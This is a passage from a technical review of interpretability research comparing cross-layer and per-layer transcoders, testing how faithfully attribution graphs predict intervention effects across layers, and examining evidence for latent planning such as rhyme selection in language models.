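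The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the CLT graph. The graph contained a group of features that promotes "sell" and a feature that fires only at the commas in this list. These connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify individual words or are active on every input. A researcher with only this graph would probably conclude that the model had memorised the phrase and used no general grammar.

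The steering results show that the verb-list features can affect grammar in texts the model has not memorised. They don't show how much the model relies on these features for the licence, because steering can push their activity beyond its usual range. Reducing the features' activity to zero and no further would be a better test. The features were inactive in nine of the 20 verb lists, so they are only part of whatever the model uses to recognise such lists.

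A critic of the study suggested that the CLT might simply have missed one feature in this case. The researchers replied that missing middle features is the failure they predict, and that they were working on more cases. The critic's explanation is still plausible, because two dictionaries trained on the same data can differ in many of their features. To test it, the researchers could train several CLTs and several sets of per-layer transcoders on the same data. If the verb-list features appeared in most of the per-layer sets but in none of the CLTs, the CLTs would be unlikely to have missed them by chance.

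Memorised text may also be an unrepresentative test. The researchers report that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences, which they can't yet explain. They also say that the CLT may be right about the licence and that the per-layer transcoders may have added steps that the model doesn't take.

### Per-layer transcoders can also be wrong

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a per-layer transcoder can add a mechanism. The original network computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons:

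|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On random inputs, the transcoder recovers these two parts for each input. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of it was one repeated input, with the value 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that activates on this input and produces its three outputs at once, a mechanism the original network does not have. The extra feature appeared only when the data contained a repeated input and training rewarded sparsity, because activating one feature is sparser than activating three.

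The MIT licence may appear repeatedly in training data, so either type of transcoder could contain features for memorised licence text even if the language model handles that text with more general features.

Olah argues that a per-layer transcoder can differ only so much from the original model, because it has to match the real activity after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also has to match every layer's output, but it can predict the output of layer 15 directly from the residual stream at layer 5, so it has more freedom to replace several nonlinear steps with one.

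Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the right features, even within a single layer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained transcoders on a network whose true features were known. The transcoders had a reconstruction error of only 0.01, but the directions they wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. SAEs did worse, at 0.465.

Another check compares a transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, with that of the original MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* does this for per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the late layers, a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons matched its Jacobian more closely than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. Features that closely resemble single neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' match.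 So a step that appears only in a per-layer graph still needs to be confirmed by an ablation or other intervention.

### Does a skipped step matter if the predictions are right?

One critic argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads researchers to make wrong predictions about new inputs. On this view, the study should have looked for inputs on which the CLT and the original network disagree, for example among values other than 1 and −1. The one-layer formula above shows that such disagreements are possible, although it is not the CLT the researchers trained.

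The researchers replied that correct predictions are not enough. Two programs can both get every multiplication right, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. An explanation that mistook one for the other would predict every answer but describe the wrong calculation.

This disagreement is partly about what a researcher wants the graph for. A CLT that merges two steps may do no harm if the aim is to learn which words in a prompt affect an answer, but a researcher who wants to intervene on an intermediate result needs a graph that includes it. In the toy network, the CLT predicts the answer to every normal input, but its graph wrongly implies that setting e, f, g and h to zero between the layers would leave the answer unchanged, when doing so would remove the answer. The critic's standard would therefore also count against the CLT if it covered interventions as well as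 new inputs.

### Possible remedies

The researchers think the most promising change is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors in the penalty, so that writing to nine layers is penalized nine times as much as writing to one, but they had not tested it. Another researcher, who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 models, reported little difference in how unevenly the active features were distributed across layers. The change also made the constant c harder to set, because decoder lengths varied more.

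The tanh function may explain why the change had so little effect. In the earlier example, adding up the lengths would raise c · ‖w‖ · a from 2 to 4 when the feature gains its second decoder. But the penalty would rise only from 0.964 to 0.999, so the extra decoder would still add much less to the penalty than a new feature would. The change would work as intended only for weak features, where tanh is nearly linear. Replacing tanh for strong features might work better, but one informal trial is too little evidence to decide.

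A second proposal is to discourage large differences in the number of active features between layers. As a comparison for their own method, Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT with exactly ten active features per layer. It left 27.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.1% when the CLT could distribute the same total freely, and its replacement score was 0.58 instead of 0.62. The even distribution therefore made the CLT only slightly worse on both measures. The experiment did not test whether it prevents skipped steps. A layer could have ten active features for other purposes while an early feature still wrote the result of a real step.

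Researchers could also limit how far each feature writes, for example to the next five layers. In an 80-layer model, this would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. The limit would rule out the longest shortcuts, but many steps are close together. In Arora and colleagues' experiments with months, the answer emerged within about three layers of the intermediate result, so a feature that could write five layers ahead could skip that step. Lindsey and colleagues list such limits as an open question, mainly as a way to reduce the cost of training.

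Olah proposes training a transcoder to match the original MLP's Jacobian as well as its output:

penalty = ‖ J(MLP) − J(transcoder) ‖²

Calculating the Jacobian-matching penalty in full would take a lot of compute, but random vectors give an estimate with much less. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the false memorisation feature, though some other features remained slightly rotated. Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian exactly in real models, because superposition adds many small effects to it that a good transcoder should leave out.

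The same idea would detect the shortcut in the XOR network. On a true input, raising e slightly raises i by the same amount. The CLT has no active second-layer features, so its prediction of i doesn't change with e. However, the penalty would also apply when a later layer reads a feature and only strengthens it. The CLT might then need a separate feature at each layer, which is the repetition it was meant to avoid. This supports the researchers' suspicion that there may be a fundamental tension between faithful steps and short graphs.

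Linear skip connections may avoid part of that trade-off. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) adds a direct linear map from each MLP's input to the transcoder's output, so the sparse features need to represent only what the map can't. A linear map can carry or rotate a feature but can't compute the AND in the XOR network. On a Gemma 3 1B prompt about an acronym, these connections reduced the number of features needed to explain a given share of the influence, for both CLTs and per-layer transcoders.

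Lindsey and colleagues found less benefit from skip connections. In GPT-2, adding them to per-layer transcoders made the reconstructions of MLP outputs more accurate but didn't improve the transcoders' replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, per-layer transcoders did slightly better overall with skip connections than without them, but still did worse than CLTs.

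### When to use per-layer graphs

A per-layer graph is the better starting point for checking whether a model computes an intermediate result, as when a researcher wants to distinguish calculation from memorisation. Its replacement score can be only modestly lower than a CLT's. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders at comparable sparsity, even with the same number of parameters, but that the gap was not dramatic. However, per-layer graphs have longer paths, which are more likely to end at an error node. A CLT is more useful for a first overview of a prompt, especially when the same feature would otherwise appear in many layers.

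When the two graphs differ, a researcher can remove an earlier layer's contribution from one later layer's input while leaving it in the stream for the rest of the model. Suppose layer 8 writes 1 unit of a feature, and layer 9 reads it and adds 0.5 more. Blocking the connection between them lowers the total from 1.5 to 1. In the XOR network, the same kind of block lowers the answer from 1 to 0. A partial loss in the same direction suggests amplification, while the complete loss of a different, later feature suggests a real step.

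The directions of the two features are a less reliable guide to whether the model takes a separate step. If a later layer writes at right angles to what it reads, the researchers treat that as unambiguous evidence of a separate step. But Cao and colleagues found that successive MLPs in Gemma often seem to represent the same meaning in different directions, so a change of direction could mean that the model has re-encoded a feature without computing anything new from it.

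Ablating CLT features one at a time is also a poor way to check a graph. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most such ablations have no effect, and that on average only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when ablated. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the features. Removing a group of related features together is more likely to show whether the model depends on the step they represent.

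## How well do attribution graphs predict effects many layers later?

The local replacement model behind an attribution graph matches the original model exactly, but only as long as nothing changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Researchers therefore test the graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this check is partly independent of the replacement model, because the transcoder supplies the features but the original model produces the answer.

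### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

An SAE feature belongs to one layer, so a researcher can remove it there and rerun the rest of the model. Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, adding all its decoder vectors to the residual stream during a run can double-count its effect.

Suppose layer 2 of the original model writes 1 unit of a feature, and layer 3 reads that unit and writes another. A CLT can represent both with one layer-1 feature that writes 1 unit at each of those layers, for a total of 2. If a researcher adds that feature's decoder vectors as the model runs, layer 3 reads the unit added at layer 2 and writes one of its own, and the researcher adds another there. The total is then 3 instead of 2, and the excess can grow quickly over more layers.

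Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model normally and record its MLP outputs and attention weights.
2. Choose a new strength for the feature and a range of layers to alter.
3. For each layer in the range, multiply the change in strength by the feature's decoder vector for that layer, and add the result to the recorded MLP output.
4. Run the model with the MLP outputs in the range held at these values. Later MLPs respond freely, but the attention weights keep their recorded values throughout.

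In the example, layer 3 can no longer add a unit, so the total is 2. The drawback is that no MLP inside the range can respond to the change. In the acronym prompt, the features that pass on the effect of "Analytics" start at layer 13. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before the range reached layer 13, then shrink as the range extended further, because those features could no longer respond.

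The alternative to constrained patching, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range as the change spreads. It includes effects that constrained patching blocks, but the replacement model calculates them, so they are weaker evidence about the original model. Errors also build up each time the method encodes the residual stream into features and decodes it again. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

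### Which predictions the experiment can test

An intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the experiment closely repeats the graph's calculation. The graph calculates the edge from feature A to feature B by carrying the vectors A writes along a fixed route and measuring the result with B's encoder. The experiment adds the same vectors to the same residual stream, with the same attention weights, and measures the result with the same encoder. Ameisen and colleagues note that agreement is guaranteed when the range of altered layers ends at B's layer.

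Indirect effects are the real test of an attribution graph. Suppose the graph indicates that feature A activates feature B, B activates feature C, and C promotes a word. Suppressing A lowers B almost by definition. In the replacement model, B then writes less of what C reads, but in the original model, an MLP receives a changed input and may respond differently. If C and the word's score also fall in the original model, the experiment has confirmed a prediction that the method did not guarantee.

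In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "calc: 36+59=". The attribution graph has one route for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened and the size routes stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but it predicted the new digit poorly.

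Researchers can also compare a graph with a mechanism they already know. The interpretability company Goodfire did this for GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. The CLT's most influential feature for the answer 18 is active before larger numbers, as expected. But its direct effect on the output barely depends on the year in the prompt, so it can promote 62 even after 90. Goodfire suggests the mismatch may come from measuring one feature in isolation, since the features together could produce the right comparison.

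### A correlation of 0.72

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed relative to its original strength. They compared these changes with the graphs' influence scores, which include indirect routes. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship between them. Influence scores also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than direct edges or the feature's strength did.

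The correlation shows that graphs are useful for choosing which features to test, but not that they predict the size or sign of an effect. The correlation uses rankings, which ignore size, and the researchers took absolute values because influence scores have no sign. A feature that should rise according to the graph could fall by the same amount without lowering the correlation.

Some of the agreement also comes from direct effects that the method nearly guarantees. The researchers altered each feature's own layer and the next two, so features up to three layers above it could respond only to what the researchers had added. Distant features are a harder test because the original model's layers in between have to produce the change. Separate correlations for near and distant pairs would show how far up the layers the graph's predictions hold.

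Twenty prompts are also a small sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that estimates of causal importance vary widely even between inputs of the same kind. It recommends bootstrap resampling, which recalculates a result on many random samples of the data to show how much it varies. To apply this to the 0.72, a researcher would have to resample whole prompts, since the thousands of feature pairs within one prompt are not independent.

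### Agreement fades over further layers

Ameisen and colleagues then compared the replacement model with the original more directly. They made the same change to both models at one token and recorded how the activity at each later layer differed from an unaltered run. Call the replacement model's change p and the original's change q. The cosine between p and q ignores their size, but the normalised squared error includes it:

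error = ‖p − q‖² / ‖q‖²

| The replacement model's prediction | Cosine | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction and size | 1 | 0 |
| Right size, direction off by 37° | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| No change at all | undefined | 1 |
| Right direction, three times too large | 1 | 4 |

One layer after the intervention, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. These values match the second row, which suggests the predicted change was roughly the right size and most of the error was in its direction. The cosine ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the type of change.

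The disagreement compounded over the following layers. The predicted direction became gradually less accurate, while the error in size could become extremely large, especially with larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the model's normal activity better, but here they did not predict its response to a change more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

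They suspect that the errors in size come from normalisation. The local replacement model keeps the divisors from the original run, while the original model recalculates them. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a researcher adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The new length is about 14.1, so the original model's next block receives the added vector at 71% of the size the replacement model assumes. If a similar mismatch occurs at every layer, the predicted change could be far too large.

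Both models also used frozen attention weights in this comparison. In a freely running model, the change could redirect attention as well, so the agreement may be lower.

Per-layer transcoders did about as well as the CLT. Their cosines were broadly similar, and their squared error was lower one layer after the change. After several layers, errors in the largest per-layer version grew slightly faster than the CLT's. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT may benefit from shorter routes through the replacement model.

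### How losses multiply

If a graph explains 90% of the influence at each step and the losses are independent, it explains 0.9³ ≈ 73% after three steps and only 35% after ten. These figures depend heavily on that independence. If the same missing features cause the loss at every step, the graph could still explain 90% after ten steps. If each step loses a different tenth of the original influence, the graph explains none of it after ten.

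The number of steps in a CLT graph can also understate the risk of error. An edge that spans ten layers counts as one step, but the original model can respond differently from the replacement model at any of those layers. Errors per step therefore need to be measured separately from errors per layer.

### Why case studies still succeed

Interventions often confirm the mechanisms in published graphs, which is surprising if predictions deteriorate so quickly. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to several factors and acknowledge that their case studies are a coarse test. They usually change a group of related features together and check whether other groups and the output move in the expected direction.

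Grouping features is reasonable when several have the same effect. In the acronym graph, six features promote words with a D in the right place, while only one promotes an A there, so suppressing the A feature has little effect. However, predictions pass more easily when only their direction is checked. The replacement model's errors in size grow faster than its errors in direction, so a prediction can pass even when its size is badly wrong.

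The researchers also try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Suppose an irrelevant feature has a 10% chance of producing an apparent effect in any one range. Across ten independent ranges, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Neighbouring ranges are not independent, so the real risk is lower, but it is still greater than for a single test. Choosing the range on some prompts and testing it on others would remove this added risk.

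Constrained patching may explain much of the apparent success over long distances. If the altered range runs from layer 1 to layer 12 of an 18-layer model, the researcher adds everything the CLT predicts for those 12 layers, and the original model's MLPs respond freely only after layer 12. A successful result therefore supports the last part of the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that changing layer 1 alone would make the original model write those contributions at layers 2 to 12. A stricter test would change only layer 1's output, let every later MLP respond, and compare what each one writes with the CLT's prediction. It could also reveal intermediate steps that the CLT had skipped.

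To change an answer, Ameisen and colleagues often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength instead of zero. A factor of −1 subtracts twice the feature's normal contribution, and a factor of −5 subtracts six times as much. In the acronym example, suppressing the feature for an A had only a minor effect at −1 but a visible one at −5. The researchers suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism and need stronger steering to compensate for the parts left unchanged.

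This explanation is plausible, because other features and unexplained activity may carry some of the same information. But CLT features never have negative strengths in normal use, and large changes can push the residual stream out of the range where small changes have little effect. The result then shows the effect of a strong push along the feature's direction, which may differ from the feature's effect on the prompt. Testing a series of strengths, with random changes of the same size as a control, would help distinguish these effects.

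Larger automated tests reduce the risk that researchers have picked favourable examples. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to short test prompts and labels each group with a concept. It reports 45,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B that swap one entity for another, across four kinds of factual question. The labelled groups behaved as predicted when steered in all four. This is good evidence that the labels are useful for steering, but the tests do not measure how accuracy changes with the number of layers crossed.

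### What frozen attention leaves out

Some graphs miss the central part of a computation because they hold attention fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. The original graph connects the first "Sally" directly to the answer. It shows that attention carried the name forward, but not why the model attended to that word.

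The same problem arises when the model has to choose whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. Improving the MLP transcoders would not fix either graph, because the missing step is in the attention weights.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include this step. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score that depends on the residual stream at both. The query is the token that looks for information, and the key is the token it may attend to. If SAE features with strengths aᵢ and directions dᵢ are active at the query, and features with strengths bⱼ and directions kⱼ at the key, the score is

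score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ · (dᵢ · W · kⱼ) + bias and error terms

where the matrix W contains the head's learned weights for comparing the two tokens. If a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 3 and their directions give a value of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Ranking these contributions shows which pairs of features draw attention to a token.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already copied to the "Sally" token the information that it follows "Aunt". When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

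In the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Steering these features on the different options changed the model's choice. The fix is only partial because error nodes obscure the information that comes from other tokens and produces these features.

With this method, the researchers also found an unexpected mechanism when they asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Changing the colour features that these heads read flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model did not clearly work out the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow".

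### The cost of tracing attention

To explain an edge, researchers also need to know which attention heads carried it, and this becomes difficult when the edge spans many layers. If each layer has 16 heads, and an effect can either pass through one of them or stay in the residual stream, there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible paths through five layers, even before counting the tokens it could pass through.

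Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer and passes through at most one head. But this loses the short routes of a CLT graph, so an effect that spans ten layers needs ten edges, each with its own possible error. The effects through MLPs are also no longer linear, so an edge may be valid only for very small changes on that prompt.

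Self-repair also complicates the tests. To block induction, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads normally compensate. Another limitation is that a token can gain attention because the scores of other tokens fall, and the researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

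In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) trace credit backwards from a chosen output word through the whole model. Their method includes the effect of changing attention weights, which frozen-attention graphs omit. On factual sentences, they kept only the input tokens that the method ranked highest and replaced the rest with zeros. Llama 3.1 8B recovered more of its original confidence with this method than with any other tested. The average score across different numbers of kept tokens was 33.9, against 25.8 for the next best method. This supports the method's ranking of input tokens. However, the method assigns credit to tokens, heads and neurons instead of sparse features, and the researchers choose the weights that divide credit between the routes through attention.

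### Training for faithful responses

To improve a replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues trained a full set of GPT-2 transcoders on the final output as well as on each layer's activity. The replacement's predictions moved closer to the original's, with the KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20. However, the graph did not become more complete, as the replacement score fell slightly from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers think a different balance between the two training goals might work.

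Running a mixture of original and replacement layers is a more demanding test. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse adapters to reproduce the differences between a base model and a version trained for reasoning. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the adapters still matched the reasoning model's internal activity closely, but the output became much less accurate when the researchers replaced only some layers. The problem would have been easy to miss in a fully replaced model, where later adapters can learn to compensate for earlier ones.

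*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers at all tokens. CLTs and per-layer transcoders behaved similarly. Unlike a local replacement model, this test does not add the reconstruction errors back, so it measures how errors accumulate on normal inputs, not how the model responds to an intervention.

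*STR* (2026) replaces one MLP with a transcoder and uses interventions during training so that steering the transcoder produces a chosen behaviour. This may make steering more reliable, but it is a different goal from faithfulness, because a faithful transcoder would reproduce the original model's response even when that response was unwanted.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, go further by dividing up the model's own weights instead of training a substitute for its MLPs. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

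W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction and writes another. The method is trained to find, for every input, a small set of pieces that can reproduce the output. That set must still reproduce the output when any combination of the other pieces is removed, including combinations an adversary chooses to cause the most damage. This prevents a decomposition from passing only because the removed pieces happened to cancel one another. The method also covers attention, where it finds pieces that work across several heads.

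So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is too shallow to show whether the method's explanations hold over dozens of layers. Also, a method can preserve the output when unneeded pieces are removed without correctly predicting what happens when a needed piece changes.

Olah's proposal to match Jacobians addresses that second problem for a single MLP. Researchers could extend it to a block of several layers by making the same small change v to the stream in both models and penalising the difference several layers later:

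penalty = ‖ J(original, s→t) · v − J(replacement, s→t) · v ‖²

Here J(s→t) is the Jacobian, which describes how a small change at layer s affects layer t. The penalty would target the compounding errors directly, but it would cover only small changes, and a transcoder might learn to lower the penalty without reducing the errors. Olah warns that features with large weights can alter the Jacobian while being barely active. Researchers would therefore still need to test the trained replacement on full-sized ablations not used in training, and report the error separately for each distance between layers.

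## Can planning and multi-step reasoning be traced through the layers?

When a language model ends a line of verse with the right rhyme, it may have computed the rhyming word before starting the line or only on reaching the end. The finished line can look the same either way, so to tell which happened, researchers have to find a representation of the word inside the model before the word appears in the text, change that representation, and see what else changes.

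### What counts as planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept (backward planning).

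They give "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example that fails the second condition. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" anyway, so the early representation does not affect the word in between.

A probe that predicts future text meets neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four animals would appear. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, that other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The choice may depend partly on other tokens, which the swap left unchanged, but most of what the probe detected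 was not a plan stored at that token.

### An intermediate step in a single pass

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

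The researchers built an attribution graph with a 30-million-feature CLT and grouped features with similar meanings. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name groups both activate features that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the capital-name group hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals.

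They then swapped the intermediate step from Texas to California. They identified features for California using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though features for places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly.

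A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain why the model answers "Sacramento" after the swap, so the model can use a US state represented in its activity to find a capital. The swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer depends on this step. The graph also contains direct edges from Dallas features to Austin features, and the researchers conclude that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

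An intermediate result can also compete with the final answer. When Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, its features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as the next token. Those same features also combine with features that recognise a further multiplication to activate the features that lead to 27.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In their rhyme study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the end of that line.

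The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem at each token in turn. This intervention changed the probability of the final word only at the newline. They also built a graph for the word "like", in which the same "rabbit" features promote comparisons. When they suppressed those features, the model rewrote the line, leading towards "habit" instead. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

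The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. That figure measures how often an injected plan takes effect, not how often the model forms one. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the CLT may have missed the others or because the model may not always plan. One line they print as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% may include near misses.

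The table counts the steps in the simplified diagrams, where one step can stand for many features and cross many layers.

| Trace | Steps from input token to output | Distance in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Austin" | 4 (Dallas, Texas, promote "Austin", output) | 1, from "Dallas" to "is" |
| "capital" to "Austin" | 4 (capital, promote a capital, promote "Austin", output) | 6, from "capital" to "is" |
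| "it" to "rabbit" | 5 ("it", rhyme sound, candidate words, promote "rabbit", output) | 6, from the newline to "starving" |
| "it" to "like" | 5 ("it", rhyme sound, candidate words, comparison, output) | 3, from the newline to "was" |

All of these traces are short, and the researchers selected them from their successes. They estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. A graph's predictions become less accurate over many layers, so the swaps and rewritten lines are stronger evidence than the graphs alone.

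### Plans two tokens long

Hanna and Ameisen looked for simpler plans in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their main task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The planned word is two tokens ahead, the shortest distance their definition allows. In a second task, the model must choose "is" or "are" to match a number, and in a third, "el" or "la" to match a Spanish noun.

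All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model did in more than 80% of the cases that required it. On the verb task, the 8B and larger models always wrote "is" when it was correct, while the smaller ones mostly failed. The smaller models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so they could do the arithmetic but failed to use the result to choose the verb.

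Using per-layer transcoders, the researchers found features for "accountant" that are active before a model writes the "an" in "an accountant". These features activate others that promote "an". Ablating the "accountant" features made "an" less likely in sentences the models had completed correctly. Where the models had failed, multiplying the strength of the "accountant" features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help.

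The "accountant" features affect "an" mostly through later features, rather than because their direction already points towards "an" in the final layer. When the researchers boosted these features while holding all others at their original values, most of the effect disappeared. The model might still treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but the researchers reply that it also plans in "there is 1 dog left", where a single unit is much less plausible.

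The 4B and 8B models seem to have part of the mechanism. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". The 14B model had many planning features active in both cases.

Planning also varies between tasks. In Spanish, even the larger models wrote "la" in no more than 60% of the cases that required it. They had few planning features for this task, and changing those features had little effect. In Chinese, numbers take a measure word that depends on the noun, much as English has "four head of cattle". In a test on ten sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features from one sentence with those from another. The models switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did better.

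### Do open models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. In the larger Qwen models, features that recognise the approaching end of the second line direct attention back to the end of the first, and attention then brings forward features for the first line's rhyme sound. When the researchers replaced those rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, the 8B and 14B models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the 14B model rhymes correctly about 60% of the time.

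That is forward planning by their definition. To test for backward planning, they kept the steering on and compared how likely the model was to reach the new rhyme from the wording it had written under steering and from its original wording. The likelihood was about the same, so the new wording did not prepare for the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, steering still changed the wording more than random sampling normally does, so a change in the intermediate words is not enough to show backward planning.

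A few circuits contained plans that were more local, such as a "night" feature that is active before the model writes "in the night". When the researchers steered ordinary stories with such features, at most 10% of the outputs were coherent, included the planned word and adapted the wording to it.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They averaged the activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference to the activity at one token at the end of a new first line. Most models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

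The test for backward planning was to remove the first line and the last word of the second, then ask the model to supply the missing word. In every model, the word fitted the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate, which suggests steering had changed how the model prepared for the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues test whether the wording alone leads to the rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether the wording adds anything when steering is already pushing towards the rhyme. Topic could also explain part of the positive result, because many words that rhyme with "light" concern light and darkness, so a vector averaged over them may carry that topic as well as the sound. A second line about darkness would then tend to end in "night" even if the model had not planned a rhyme. Comparing first lines that share a topic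 but not a rhyme would control for this.

Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word of the first line. But that word already has the sound to be rhymed, so a model could attend back to it when producing the rhyme, without planning ahead. Steering at the newline is a better test of planning because the newline has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

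In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced how later tokens read the rhyme. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that carry most of the effect forward. In one couplet, steering raised the model's preference for "sun and rain" over "every trick" from −2.6 to 5.48 logits. Giving only the two heads their steered outputs raised it to 4.61, so they recovered

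(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) ≈ 89%

of the effect. In the other three couplets they recovered 59% to 93%. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but affect the prediction mainly near its end. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn what the heads read into specific words. The traced route therefore covers most of a line of text but only about a dozen layers.

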